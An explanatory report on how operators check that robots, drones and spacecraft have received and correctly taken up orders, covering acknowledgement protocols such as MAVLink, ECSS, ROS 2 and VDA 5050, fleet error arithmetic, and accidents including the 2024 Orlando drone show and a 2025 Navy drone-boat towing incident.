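# How operators verify that a robot has understood and accepted new orders

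## What happens between giving a robot an order and the robot acting on it?

An order is a task or constraint that someone has just given to a robot, drone or driverless vehicle, as a file, a command or an ordinary sentence. The operator is the person responsible for giving the order and for letting the machine start. Between those two acts, the operator usually has some time, often short, to check with little effort whether the machine has the right task. The machine can report that the order arrived, restate its interpretation or ask a question. The operator can vary the wording to see whether the behaviour changes with it, or let the machine begin slowly and watch. Each method gives evidence about one part of the machine's internal processing and very little about the rest.

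Much of the difficulty comes from language. Keyboards and touch screens need trained users, as Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues note in *Robots That Use Language* (2020), a survey of the field, whereas anyone can say a sentence. But the robot must then connect the words to noisy sensor readings and to movements. Companies have been slow to build this ability into commercial robots. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) looked at products available in July 2025 and reported that nurses could not give spoken instructions to Moxi, a hospital delivery robot, because it would not understand them. Research robots that use large learned models can take fairly open-ended requests. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, argues that taking a wide range of requests does not by itself show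 that a robot has understood any particular one.

### One order, followed through

Quartey's running example is the order "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". Suppose the robot has wheels, a camera and one arm, and plans its actions from an explicit description of the task, so most stages produce something an operator can look at.

The robot first has to receive the order correctly. Noise can drown out words, and a speech recogniser can substitute the wrong ones. Speakers also make mistakes. Scheutz's *Robust Natural Language Dialogues for Instruction Tasks* describes pairs of people who searched an unfamiliar place over an audio link, with one directing the other from a map. They sometimes said "block" or even "book" when they meant "box". Losing the end of an order may do more harm than a garbled word, because the rest can still make sense. If only "bring the red book" arrives,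 the robot has a partial load (it lacks part of what the operator sent), but it has a complete instruction and no reason to question it. Operators can easily check that the whole order arrived. The robot can show the words it received or, for a file, return a checksum, a short number that a program computes from the contents and that almost always changes when they change.

Next the robot parses the words into a structure that a program can use. In an example from Tellex and colleagues, "red block" becomes λx: block(x) ∧ red(x), a condition met by anything that is both a block and red. In the book order, a parser must also work out that "on the table" identifies the book, not a destination. Real speech is messier, as in an instruction to Scheutz's robot in which the speaker began one destination, broke off and named the end of the hallway instead. The robot's filters removed the hesitations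 and the abandoned words, leaving the expression *turn(180);goto(endof(current-hallway))*, and a further remark about seven minutes became a time limit on the goal.

Many newer systems use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, for this translation. The model produces its output one token (a small unit of text) at a time, with each token depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step. Quartey points out that this probability does not prove that the translation keeps the user's meaning. To verify that, the operator has to check the formal expression itself or a plain-language version of it.

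Then the words have to meet the room. Several books may fit "red book", and a detector that recognises books without error can still pick the one on the shelf. Lindes and Skiker list seven ways in which people single out an object:

- by its category ("the microwave")
- by a visible property ("the green mug")
- by pointing ("this potato")
- by its position relative to something else ("the drawer next to the fridge")
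- by its place in a row ("the third drawer down")
- by its use ("the silverware drawer")
- by the conversation so far ("the knife", meaning the one from the previous step)

No camera image settles the last of these, because the answer lies in what the two parties did earlier.

Scheutz's robot caught one such failure when it was told "Get the yellow block" in a room with two yellow blocks and asked which one. It asked because the system translated "the yellow block" as ∃x (yellow(x) ∧ block(x) ∧ ∀y (yellow(y) ∧ block(y) → x = y)), which means that there is exactly one yellow block. With two blocks, the formula is false. But the system checks the formula against the robot's record of the room, not the room itself. If the camera had missed one of the blocks, the formula would have come out true and the robot would have fetched the other without asking. To verify that the robot has chosen the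 right object, an operator needs to see the object, for instance outlined in the camera picture, or hear a question such as "This red block?", the example that Tellex and colleagues use.

Even after the robot has identified the right book, it may be unable, or not allowed, to move it. A planner uses descriptions of actions that list the conditions each action requires and the effects it should have. Picking up the book, for example, requires a free gripper and a book within reach. Permission depends on constraints, which are easily lost when an order is translated into a goal. Quartey distinguishes ending at the sofa from reaching it while avoiding some region on the way; a goal that records only the final state omits the region to avoid. Other constraints are never stated. In an example from Tellex and colleagues, a person who asks for a cup does not add that the water should stay in it.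 Some learned systems estimate feasibility instead of checking it. SayCan, which Quartey describes, chooses among skills by combining a language model's score for relevance with a learned score for whether the skill can succeed in the present state. A refusal with a reason is good evidence that the robot made a check, but the absence of a refusal is much weaker evidence because the robot may have no check for the condition that matters.

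If nothing prevents the robot from carrying out the order, it can declare that it will do so. This is acceptance, usually expressed as "okay", which is ambiguous. Scheutz found that in the dialogues between people, speakers used the word in at least three ways. They used a short "okay" to mean "got it", a drawn-out one to mark the end of an action, and a rising one to ask for more information. An operator would want to know which checks the robot had passed when it said "okay".

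The robot must then adopt the order, which means that the order governs what the robot does, in place of earlier orders and habits. Scheutz's robot turned a new instruction into a goal, and a scheduler chose actions by the priority and utility of the goals they served. The robot also had a standing goal to report any green boxes. A robot built this way can record a new goal correctly and still act on an older one. An operator would see this from a display of the goal now in control or from the robot's first movements.

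Planning and movement come last, although in practice planning starts earlier, because a robot often discovers that a task is infeasible only when it fails to find a plan. In the book example, the planner looks for a sequence in which each action makes the next one possible: approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa, put the book down. A plan can fully satisfy a task description that misstates the order, so an operator who reviews the plan has to compare it with the original intention. Even a good plan may not have its intended effects. In Quartey's example, a command to close the gripper is not sufficient evidence that the robot holds the book. A reading of how far the fingers closed, or a new camera image, would be better evidence.

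### Receipt, understanding, acceptance, adoption, compliance

When people say that a robot "got" an order, they may mean any of five different things. A robot's interpretation of an order is the goal, objects and constraints it has derived from that order. Saying that the robot "understood" the order need only mean that this interpretation matches what the operator meant.

| What holds | What it means | A case in which it holds and the next does not |
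|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The whole order has reached the machine. | All ten words arrive, and the robot selects a red book on the shelf. |
| Understanding | The interpretation matches the operator's meaning. | The robot has the right book and the right sofa, but a rule bars it from that end of the room, and it declines. |
| Acceptance | The machine has declared that it will carry out the order. | The robot replies "Okay" and goes on clearing cups under an earlier order. |
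| Adoption | The order governs what the machine does. | The robot drives to the table and reaches for the book, which slips from the gripper. |
| Compliance | The machine has done what the order required, within its constraints. | |

Some of the five can happen without the one before. A robot can accept an order it has misread, which is probably the case an operator has most reason to fear, because the robot's positive reply hides the mistake. It can also comply without having understood, for instance when there is only one book in the room and the robot carries books to the sofa whatever anyone says.

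### Three kinds of machine

How much of this an operator can inspect depends on the machine's design.

A drone in a light show runs a loaded script that tells its software where to be at each moment and what colour to show. A choreographer has done all the interpreting beforehand, so the drone has no words to parse or objects to choose. "Understanding" here only means having the complete and correct file, in a format that the drone's software reads properly, with the same clock and map origin as the rest of the fleet. A program can compare the stored file with the original bit by bit. That is as certain as any check in this field, but it can't show whether the original was the right file to send. A script also doesn't adapt to change. A robot given the book order as a script would drive a set distance, lower its arm to a fixed height and close its gripper, even if someone had moved the book.

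The robot described so far plans from an explicit task description. Its memory holds statements such as *on(book, table)* and *holding(book)*, a goal, and perhaps requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as "visit A before B and never enter C". If the operator also asks for the vase, the planner reuses the same descriptions of picking up and putting down with a different object. Everything the robot will work towards is stored in readable form. Quartey cautions that a task description can pass every logical test and still refer to the wrong object.

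Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are learned models that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Most begin as a model that has learned how words and pictures go together from large collections of images and text. Developers then train it further on demonstrations, each pairing a camera image and an instruction with the movement the arm made at that moment. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the demonstrated movements. RT-2, an early VLA, outputs robot actions as well as language, so it can produce a code for the next small motion where a chatbot would produce the next piece of a word. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations on many different robots, and π0 generates continuous movements. While the robot runs, the model repeatedly takes in the current image and the instruction and outputs a short stretch of movement.

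The model can run that loop without recording which book it is going to fetch. The instruction and the image together set a very large number of intermediate values, which produce the movement. An engineer can print those values, but none of them is labelled "chosen object" or "constraint". The stored text of the instruction doesn't show how the model interpreted it. According to Quartey, such a model can use the meaning of a task without expressing it as a specification that anyone could check. The operator sees only the instruction and the motion, and each time has to infer what happened in between, including whether the instruction influenced the motion at all.

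Designers can make a robot easier to inspect by having a planner call on a learned model for single skills such as grasping, which keeps the overall task readable and leaves only the skill opaque. Quartey's system, PACTS, trains a model to produce both a movement and a running prediction of conditions such as whether the robot is holding the object. Because these are predictions rather than measurements, they are useful only to the extent that they match the results of the movements, and a developer has to test that match separately.

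### What human conversation offers as a model

People face the same problem when they talk to one another, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from psychology. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued that uttering the right sentence at the right time is not enough to add something to a conversation. Using a large collection of recorded British conversations, they described a two-phase process called grounding. First, a speaker presents an utterance. Then the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the process ends when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Roboticists also use "grounding" in a different sense, for tying language to physical objects. For Clark and Schaefer, "accepting" an utterance means accepting it as understood, not agreeing to do anything.

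A listener may have failed to notice that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words, may have heard the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may have understood. To show that the last of these holds, listeners have five kinds of evidence, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continued attention
2. starting on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer to the question
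3. acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh"
4. demonstration, for example by paraphrase
5. display, that is, repeating the words exactly

A speaker should need more evidence that the listener has understood when the message is more complicated or the purpose more demanding. Two ordinary responses to "Please pass the horseradish" are to pass it and to say "Okay". Both show understanding, but only the listener who passes it has complied.

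Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, added that people ordinarily look for positive signs of understanding and are not satisfied by a lack of visible trouble. The signs depend on what needs to be understood. When the identity of an object matters, a listener describes it in other words or points to it. When exact wording matters, the listener repeats it. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, read the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Clark and Brennan also imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine. The boy thinks he has understood, but the father doubts it and keeps testing him. An operator with a new robot is in much the same position as the father.

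In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that an order, warning or promise does not fully succeed unless the hearer grasps both the meaning of the words and their force, that is, whether they are an order, a piece of advice or a passing remark. He called this securing uptake. Force is a practical problem for a robot in a living room, because "that book belongs on the sofa" may or may not be an instruction. Uptake is also distinct from obedience. In Austin's example, a man on a desert island is told to pick up wood and understands the order completely, but replies that he does not take orders from the speaker.

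These steps apply quite well to machines, but the ranking of evidence does not. Verbatim repetition ranks highest for people, presumably because someone who can repeat a number has heard it and is holding it in mind. A machine can repeat the operator's ten words without having parsed any of them, so its repetition proves little more than receipt. A paraphrase is better evidence if whatever produces it also controls the movement. One mind does both in a person, but in a robot one program may compose the sentence while another drives the arm, and the two may have different books as their target. "Okay" is even weaker evidence than repetition, since a programmer can attach it to any event, including the arrival of a message.

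A robot's acceptance of an order also carries no social obligation. On Austin's account, someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised and has to act accordingly, and other people can hold him to it. A robot that declares "I will bring the book" has no social standing to lose, so the operator can rely on its acceptance only as far as the engineering between that message and the motors allows.

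In conversation, people can discover a misunderstanding late and still correct it easily. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a man asks who evaluates a property, is told that the building society's surveyor does, and explains that he meant who decides the asking price. The answer revealed the misunderstanding, and he needed only one more sentence to correct it. When a robot receives an order, however, the equivalent of that answer is the action itself. An operator who waits for this evidence gets it when the arm is already moving or the drones have left the ground.

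## What does a machine's acknowledgement of an order prove?

An acknowledgement is a message from the machine that an order has arrived or passed a stated check, and the operator usually gets it before anything moves. Unlike a person's "okay", it tends to have a written definition, so the operator can look up what the machine had to check before sending it. The definitions are narrower than the words suggest. "Accepted" may mean that a drone has every item of a flight plan, or only that a function written by a developer returned "yes".

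### Uploading a flight plan to a drone

MAVLink is a family of messages that many small drones exchange with a ground station, the operator's computer. It represents a flight plan as a numbered list of items, such as waypoints and a landing. Under MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, the upload of a plan with 12 items goes like this:

1. The ground station announces that the plan has 12 items.
2. The drone requests item 0.
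3. The ground station sends item 0, with its command, position and sequence number.
4. The drone requests item 1, and the exchange repeats until the drone has item 11.
5. The drone sends a final acknowledgement with the result "accepted" and makes the new plan its current one.

The drone has the total number of items and requests each one by number, so it detects a missing item. If item 7 does not arrive, the drone requests it again after a recommended wait of 250 milliseconds, up to five times. If item 8 arrives first, the drone drops it and requests item 7 again. An error cancels the upload and leaves the old plan in place.

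The final "accepted" shows that the drone received as many items as the ground station announced, in the right order, and reported no error. It doesn't show that the announced number was right. If a faulty export drops the last waypoint from a 12-item plan, the ground station will announce 11 items, send 11 and get an accurate acknowledgement. The message also covers only one kind of plan. The geofence (a boundary for the flight) and the rally points (safe places to fly to) are separate plans, and ArduPilot's *Mission Upload / Download*, the instructions for a widely used autopilot, describes a separate upload for each. A drone can therefore acknowledge today's route while it still has the geofence for last week's site.

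An item can also arrive with a wrong value. MAVLink transmits latitude as a whole number, the degrees multiplied by ten million, so 69.69 degrees becomes 696900000. If a ground station skips the multiplication, the value is rounded to 70 because the field holds only whole numbers. The drone then divides by ten million and reads a latitude of 0.000007 degrees, less than a metre from the equator. It may well reject such a distant waypoint, but checking the count and the sequence numbers would not reveal the error.

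A missing acknowledgement also proves little. The drone switches to the new plan when it sends the final message, so if the radio link drops that message, the drone has the new plan but the ground station has no confirmation. The operator should then query the drone for its current plan rather than assume the old one still applies.

### What "accepted" means for a single command

Operators also send single commands outside a plan, for example to take off or change speed. MAVLink's *Command Protocol* requires a reply to each, and the ground station resends the command if none comes. The reply contains one of these results:

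| Result | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The command is valid and the drone will try to act on it. | Whether the action starts, finishes or works |
| In progress | The drone is carrying out a long-running command. | Whether it will finish |
| Temporarily rejected | The drone will not take the command now, for instance because it is busy. | Whether it will take the command later |
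| Denied | The drone refuses the command, and waiting will not help. | The reason, unless the drone adds a code for it |
| Unsupported | The drone's software does not handle the command as sent. | Whether it would handle it in MAVLink's other command format |
| Failed | The drone tried and did not succeed. | How far it got |
| Cancelled | The drone stopped a long-running command. | What the unfinished action left behind |

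"Accepted" is the result most likely to mislead because it has two meanings. MAVLink defines it as meaning that the drone will try to carry out the command, but the drone also sends the same code when a long-running command has finished successfully. In the source code of PX4, another open-source autopilot, the comment beside the code reads "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". A programmer who relied on that comment could treat a take-off as done when the code meant only that the drone would try.

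The reply also identifies only the type of command, not the individual message. If a ground station sends "change speed to 5" and then "change speed to 8" and receives one "accepted", it can't tell which speed the drone accepted. A contributor to *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, a mailing-list discussion among MAVLink developers, confirmed that there is no reliable way to tell such commands apart. The advice there was for the drone to handle one command at a time and temporarily reject the next. The same contributor pointed out that developers design commands so that repeating one does no harm, which makes exact duplicates safe but doesn't help with two commands that have different values.

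### Separate reports from a spacecraft

European spacecraft builders divide the acknowledgement into stages. Their standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-41C, comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint body of space agencies and industry. Under ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2016), each request from the ground contains four switches, with which the sender can ask for four reports of success:

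- **Acceptance:** the on-board program has made its initial checks, for instance that the request is not corrupted and that the service it needs is available.
- **Start:** the conditions for beginning the task hold.
- **Progress:** the conditions for a particular step hold.
- **Completion:** the conditions that should hold at the end do hold.

"Acceptance" here is closer to receipt than to a promise to carry out the order. Each mission's engineers must declare which checks acceptance includes, and without that list a ground controller can't know what the report proves.

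The meaning of a completion report also depends on the engineers' choices. ECSS notes that a report of successful completion means only that the on-board service has checked the end conditions defined for that request. If the end condition for a command to open a valve is that the software has sent the signal to open, the spacecraft will report completion even when the valve sticks. As with the gripper in the book example, a condition based on a sensor reading would be better evidence. If the engineers defined no end condition, the report shows only that no step failed.

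The spacecraft reports failures whether or not the sender has set the switches. Even so, silence doesn't prove that a request succeeded, because the spacecraft also sends no report when a request never reaches it.

These rules may change. A draft revision (ECSS, 2024) lists a new approach to request verification among its main changes. A conference talk, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo, 2025), still described the update as upcoming.

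### Robots that can turn an order down

ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, uses a mechanism called actions for tasks that take some time. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019), who set out the design of actions, give the example of washing all the dishes. A client program sends the goal to an action server, the program that would carry it out. The server quickly accepts or rejects the goal, may send feedback such as the percentage completed, and then returns a result, here the number of dishes cleaned. ROS's *Enum GoalResponse* lists two forms of acceptance, one for starting immediately and one for starting later.

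Neither form implies any particular check. In ROS's *rclpy.action.server module*, which is for servers written in Python, the robot's developer supplies one function that handles new goals and another that executes the accepted ones. The first function could verify that there is water and detergent, or it could accept every goal. To learn what acceptance proves on a given robot, an operator has to read that function or ask whoever wrote it. The developer's code also fills in the feedback and the result, so the operator has to check those in the same way.

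Biggs and colleagues recommend settings that guarantee the client a response, because otherwise a robot could execute an action without the client knowing. Cancelling leaves similar uncertainty, because the server's reply lists the goals it will try to cancel, and the client learns only later whether each one stopped.

Factory vehicles that follow VDA 5050 check more before they take an order. This interface, from the German automotive association VDA and the engineering association VDMA, connects mobile robots to fleet control, the central software that assigns their work. The current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), defines an order as a chain of places and the routes between them. Fleet control sends the order over a wireless network on a "best effort" basis, which doesn't guarantee delivery, and the robot sends no separate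 acknowledgement. Instead, fleet control checks the robot's state message for the order's identifier and update number. The robot publishes this message when it receives an order and at least every 30 seconds.

Before taking over a new order, the robot checks:

- that the message has the correct format
- that it has no other order in progress
- that it is close enough to the starting point
- that it can perform every action in the order
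- that it has a map for every area the order mentions

A robot ordered to lift a load higher than its forks can reach will reject the order and keep reporting why until it accepts another one. Passing these tests shows that an order fits the robot, at least in the respects tested, which is more than MAVLink's "accepted" shows.

The checks still leave gaps. A robot keeps the identifier of a cancelled order in its state message, so fleet software that checks only the identifier could mistake a cancelled order for a live one. The software also has to check the list of places the robot still has to visit. The map check covers the map's name but not its version, so a robot with last month's map of a hall passes. Fleet control is responsible for enabling the right version. A new set of zones, such as areas that robots may not enter, stays disabled until fleet control sends another command. Until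 then, a robot can have a no-entry zone in its memory and still drive through it.

### Which fault each check catches

The most common safeguard behind these messages is the checksum. The sender attaches one to the message, and the receiver calculates it again and compares the two. ECSS describes two methods, one of which is the cyclic redundancy code. It treats the bits of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides that by a fixed polynomial and uses the remainder as the checksum. A 16-bit remainder has 65,536 possible values, so a message scrambled at random will match by luck about once in 65,536 times. With 32 bits the figure is about once in 4.3 billion. A checksum on each message can't reveal that another message never came, and other faults need other safeguards:

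| Fault | Caught by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bits change during transmission. | A checksum on each message | A count of items |
| An item is missing. | A count with numbered items, or a checksum of the whole order | A checksum on each message |
| An old order arrives late. | An order identifier with a rising version number | Any checksum, because the old order is intact |
| The connection breaks halfway through. | Loading that takes effect only when complete | Acknowledgements of single items |
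| A restart restores old data. | An identifier or a copy of the stored order, obtained after the restart | Every acknowledgement from before the restart |
| The operator sends the wrong order. | None of these | All of these |

VDA 5050 shows how version numbers work. Suppose a robot is carrying out update 4 of an order. If update 3 arrives late, the robot reports it as outdated and continues with update 4. If update 4 arrives again with the same content, the robot ignores it, because fleet control has probably just sent it again. If the second update 4 has different content, the robot keeps the first and issues a warning. ECSS points out that a counter eventually wraps around to its first value, so identifiers on a long mission also need a timestamp to stay unique.

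Under MAVLink, a drone should keep its old plan until it has the whole new one, and spacecraft follow a similar rule. A request may load several registers, the small memory cells that configure a device. If one instruction fails its checks, the spacecraft must reject the whole request, because a partial load could leave the device in an unknown or inconsistent state. When a request only reads registers, the spacecraft carries out the valid instructions and reports the faulty ones, presumably because an incomplete reading changes nothing.

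A restart can make an acknowledgement outdated, which is easy to overlook because the acknowledgement was true when the machine sent it. For example, a drone might acknowledge a new plan but lose power before writing it to permanent storage. After restarting, it would load yesterday's plan, which is complete and has a valid checksum. MAVLink drones can reveal the change by regularly broadcasting separate identifiers for the current flight plan, geofence and rally points, which the ground station compares with the ones it recorded after the upload. An identifier of zero can mean either that the drone has no plan or that its software does not support the feature.

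The most thorough of these checks is to download the stored order and compare it with the original item by item. MAVLink allows this, though it takes time and bandwidth. A single comparison can detect corruption, missing items and old plans, as long as the copy comes from the memory that the drone will fly from. But it can miss encoding errors, because the same program usually encodes the plan for upload and decodes the downloaded copy. If the program converts feet to metres with the wrong factor during upload and reverses the same mistake during download, the two plans will match. A separately written program would be more likely to expose the error.

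### A correct copy of the wrong order

Checksums, counts, version numbers and downloaded copies help to establish that the order in the machine's memory matches the one the ground station sent. The operator also needs the sent order to match the intended one. If the operator selects Tuesday's file on Wednesday, or types 50 metres instead of 15, the order is wrong before the machine receives it, and better loading only makes it more certain that the machine has the wrong order.

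Rules for rejecting orders catch some of these mistakes by luck. If fleet control sends a robot an order meant for one in another hall, the robot will probably report that the starting point is out of range. But an order to fetch the wrong pallet from the right aisle passes every test. The ECSS standard explicitly leaves protection against inadequate operations to each mission. To compare *S* with *I*, a person has to see the content of the order in a form they can judge, such as the route on a map or the machine's restatement of what the order means.

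### Five hundred machines

Small error rates add up across a fleet. Suppose an operator loads 500 drones for a light show, and each drone independently has a 0.1% chance of a failed load that nobody detects. Each is correctly loaded with probability 0.999, so the probability for all of them is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.606, or about 61%.

In the other 39% of cases, at least one drone takes off with bad data. Exactly one does in 30% of all cases, and two or more do in 9%. To be 99% confident that every drone has good data, the operator would need an undetected failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 per drone. An incomplete upload to a fleet was one of the causes of the accident at a drone show in Orlando in December 2024.

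Five hundred "accepted" messages do not improve the 61%, because the calculation assumes that the badly loaded drones sent them too. Checking identifiers across the fleet can improve it. Each drone computes an identifier from its stored file, and the operator's computer compares it with a list of expected identifiers. The computer needs a list because each drone in a light show has its own path and therefore its own file, although some values, such as the show version and the map origin, should be the same for all. This check works only if the identifier is derived from the content of the plan. MAVLink also lets autopilot developers use a random number, which shows whether a drone's plan has changed since the upload, but the operator can't predict that number from the file and so can't list it in advance.

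If the comparison catches 99% of the bad loads, the undetected failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 per drone, and the chance that no bad load remains undetected rises to 0.99999^500, about 99.5%. The comparison might miss the other 1% because some drones repeat the identifier they received instead of computing it from memory. The operator also learns which drones to reload or leave on the ground, including any that do not answer, since 497 matching replies give no information about the other three.

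Even if each drone loads a new show completely or not at all, some drones can end up on the new show while others stay on the old one. VDA 5050's handling of maps suggests a remedy. Fleet control first has every robot download the new map, which doesn't change the map in use. Once the robots report that they have it, fleet control enables it with a separate command. Some robots may miss that command, so fleet control needs to compare versions again afterwards.

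All of this assumes that failures are independent. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that affects every drone, such as a program that exports an old version of the show. Then all 500 drones are correct 99.9% of the time and all 500 are wrong the rest of the time. The average number of bad drones is 0.5 in both cases, but independent faults, when they occur, usually spoil only one or two drones.

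Comparing the drones with one another can't detect the shared fault, because every drone has it. Comparing them with the list also fails if the list came from the same export. It would be more useful to examine any one drone thoroughly, for example by working out from its stored data where it will fly and comparing that with the design the choreographer approved. That examination would almost certainly miss a single damaged file among 500, so finding one requires a quick check of every drone.

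Some faults affect only part of a fleet. If 40 of the drones have older software, they may hold the right file but read one field differently. Their identifiers will still match the list, so the comparison should also include the software version.

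## What has gone wrong when orders were incomplete, wrong or sent by mistake?

An order can go wrong in at least four ways before a machine moves. The machine may load only part of an order, load a complete order with the wrong content, receive an order sent by mistake, or reject an order that the operator meant to send. An accident can involve more than one of these problems. The best-documented accident, at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, involved both wrong content and an incomplete update. The investigators' emphasis shifted between their early findings and their final report.

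### The Orlando drone show, December 2024

Sky Elements, a drone show company, planned to fly 500 drones over Lake Eola at about 6.30 pm on 21 December 2024. Each was a Uvify IFO, which has four propellers, measures about 27 centimetres across and weighs roughly a kilogram. The order consisted of a flight path for each drone, a geofence, and a centre point and heading that placed the whole show on the map.

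The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, which came out in January 2025, covers the minutes before take-off. The final report followed on 15 September 2026, and WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news story, gives its findings on the show's settings. Three of them were wrong:

- The centre of the show was about 5 metres from where it should have been.
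- The heading was off by about 7 degrees.
- The geofence had a 5-metre buffer. Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop.

A misplaced centre moves every path by the same amount, while a wrong heading moves each point by 2*r* sin(θ/2), where *r* is its distance from the point of rotation and θ is the heading error. A 7-degree error moves a point 10 metres away by 1.2 metres and a point 100 metres away by 12 metres, so a mistake that is hard to see at the launch site can be large at the far edge of the show. According to WDBO, the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

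The buffer is presumably the distance a drone can stray before the fence takes effect, so a five-metre buffer would let it stray further than a one-metre buffer. Investigators counted the setting as a reduction in safety, and it made the effect of the wrong heading worse.

The misplaced centre also caused the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths, probably because the software matched each drone to a path by where the drone stood. If the drones stood a metre apart, a 5-metre error would equal five places in the grid. A drone could then receive an intact path meant for another drone and have to cross its neighbours to follow it.

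The crew's adjustment to the centre also reached only 498 of the 500 drones, and the other two kept different positions. This partial load may have done no harm, because the crew removed two drones before take-off for another reason. If those were the same two, all the drones that flew had the same centre.

The NTSB initially reported a much larger omission, that the crew had never sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. WDBO's account of the final report doesn't mention this, and the probable cause in that report is the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site, so the unsent file is best treated as a preliminary finding. One mistake could explain both findings, for instance if the crew corrected the centre and then didn't send the recalculated paths, but that is a guess.

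The preparations had looked normal to the crew. The pilot told investigators that they had made the preflight checks, confirmed that the software matched on all the show computers and laid out the grid. Then about five drones would not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before showtime all 500 drones were on the network. They restarted the whole fleet to bring it into "show ready" mode. Everything showed green except on two drones, which they removed. They armed the others and began the countdown.

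The drones were supposed to rise in even layers, but they shifted position and height as they moved towards the first picture of the show, and some collided. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports from the final findings that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. One of them climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then came down, reaching 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence. Less than a minute after take-off, it hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest at about 45 miles per hour, and he needed open-heart surgery. A geofence works through a drone's own software and motors, so it may do little to stop a drone that is already out of control.

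The uneven layers were clear evidence that something was wrong, but by then the pilot considered none of his options safe. He let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air would be more dangerous, given the steps involved and their flight paths.

The pilot of another 500-drone show had faced a similar problem over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. According to ATSB (2025), Australia's transport safety investigator, he could tell shortly after launch that drones were out of position, both by sight and from errors on the ground station. The drones still began moving automatically towards the show area, and more serious errors followed. Whatever displaced the drones, the signs again appeared after launch, when the next stage of the flight would start unless somebody stopped it.

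### What changed after Orlando

WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings before launch. The company first proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, more time on site, extra pilot training, and a rule that the chief pilot or a second-in-command must verify that the crew has completed every step. By the time of the final report, the company also required two certified pilots at every show and signed checklists, and had introduced larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Locking the settings should help with the fence in particular, since a user could no longer leave an old value on a laptop by forgetting to change it.

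Sky Elements agreed with the findings and acknowledged that its crew had not followed company procedures that night. The pilot, who had worked about 300 shows in three years, told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and another run through his checklist would have made the difference. His remark suggests he knew what to check but felt unable to delay the show, a problem that a better status display would not solve.

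The FAA later suspended a remote pilot's licence for safety violations at the show. It also suspended the waiver that let the company fly its shows, but has since allowed flights again, as WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones* reports. The boy's mother sued the city, Sky Elements, the drone's manufacturer and SPH Engineering, which developed its software, according to News 6's *Mother of boy injured in downtown Orlando holiday drone show sues city*. The parties have reached a confidential settlement, which still needs a judge's approval.

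### Why green did not mean loaded

The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't define "green". The term may have covered conditions such as battery charge, satellite positioning and the network connection, which a drone can report accurately without having the right flight path. The crew had just restarted the fleet to make it "show ready", so a green indicator may have meant little more than that the restart had worked.

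The restart may also have removed the crew's best warning. Five drones had rejected the launch data, which revealed a loading problem. After the restart no drone was rejecting anything, but that could equally mean that every drone had accepted the data or that nobody had sent it again. If the preliminary finding about the unsent file was right, the crew fixed the connection and then took a working connection as evidence that the data had loaded.

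If green had instead meant "this drone has the complete current file", it would have caught an unsent file, and probably the two drones that missed the update. Finding the wrong centre would still have required somebody to compare the order with the real world, because every drone would have had a correct copy of a wrong order.

The drones' own position measurements could have supplied the data for such a comparison. Their average is the centre of the actual grid, which should nearly coincide with the average of the planned starting points, whichever drone has which path. If each drone's measurement has an independent error of about 1 metre, the error in the average of 500 is about 1/√500, or 0.04 metres. Averaging doesn't remove satellite positioning errors that all the drones share, but these would have to be large to hide a displacement of 5 metres. The direction of a row of drones would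 give a similar check on the heading.

### The Navy boat under tow, June 2025

An order that nobody intended to give caused an accident at Channel Islands Harbor in California on 23 June 2025, so a correct file would not have prevented it. The US Navy was testing small drone boats, and support vessels were towing them out to sea. The fullest account is a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which the blog Isegoria reproduces in *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The crews were supposed to keep the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off until the boats were well away from the harbour.

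A safety lock kept each boat out of autonomy mode. According to Manson, an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled the lock. Autonomy mode then came on, though she doesn't explain what switched it on. In that mode the boat, which ran software from the defence company L3Harris, always had to stay 80 metres from every other object.

The requirement made sense in open water but was impossible to meet on a tow line, assuming the line was shorter than 80 metres. The drone boat pulled away, sped up and slowed down, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and its captain went into the water. He had been able to see what the drone boat was doing but had no way to take control of it. The drone boat then turned and came towards him at speed. The 80-metre rule would not explain this, and the reason remains unclear. Another captain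 put his vessel in between, and a third boat's crew pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone boat first moved off.

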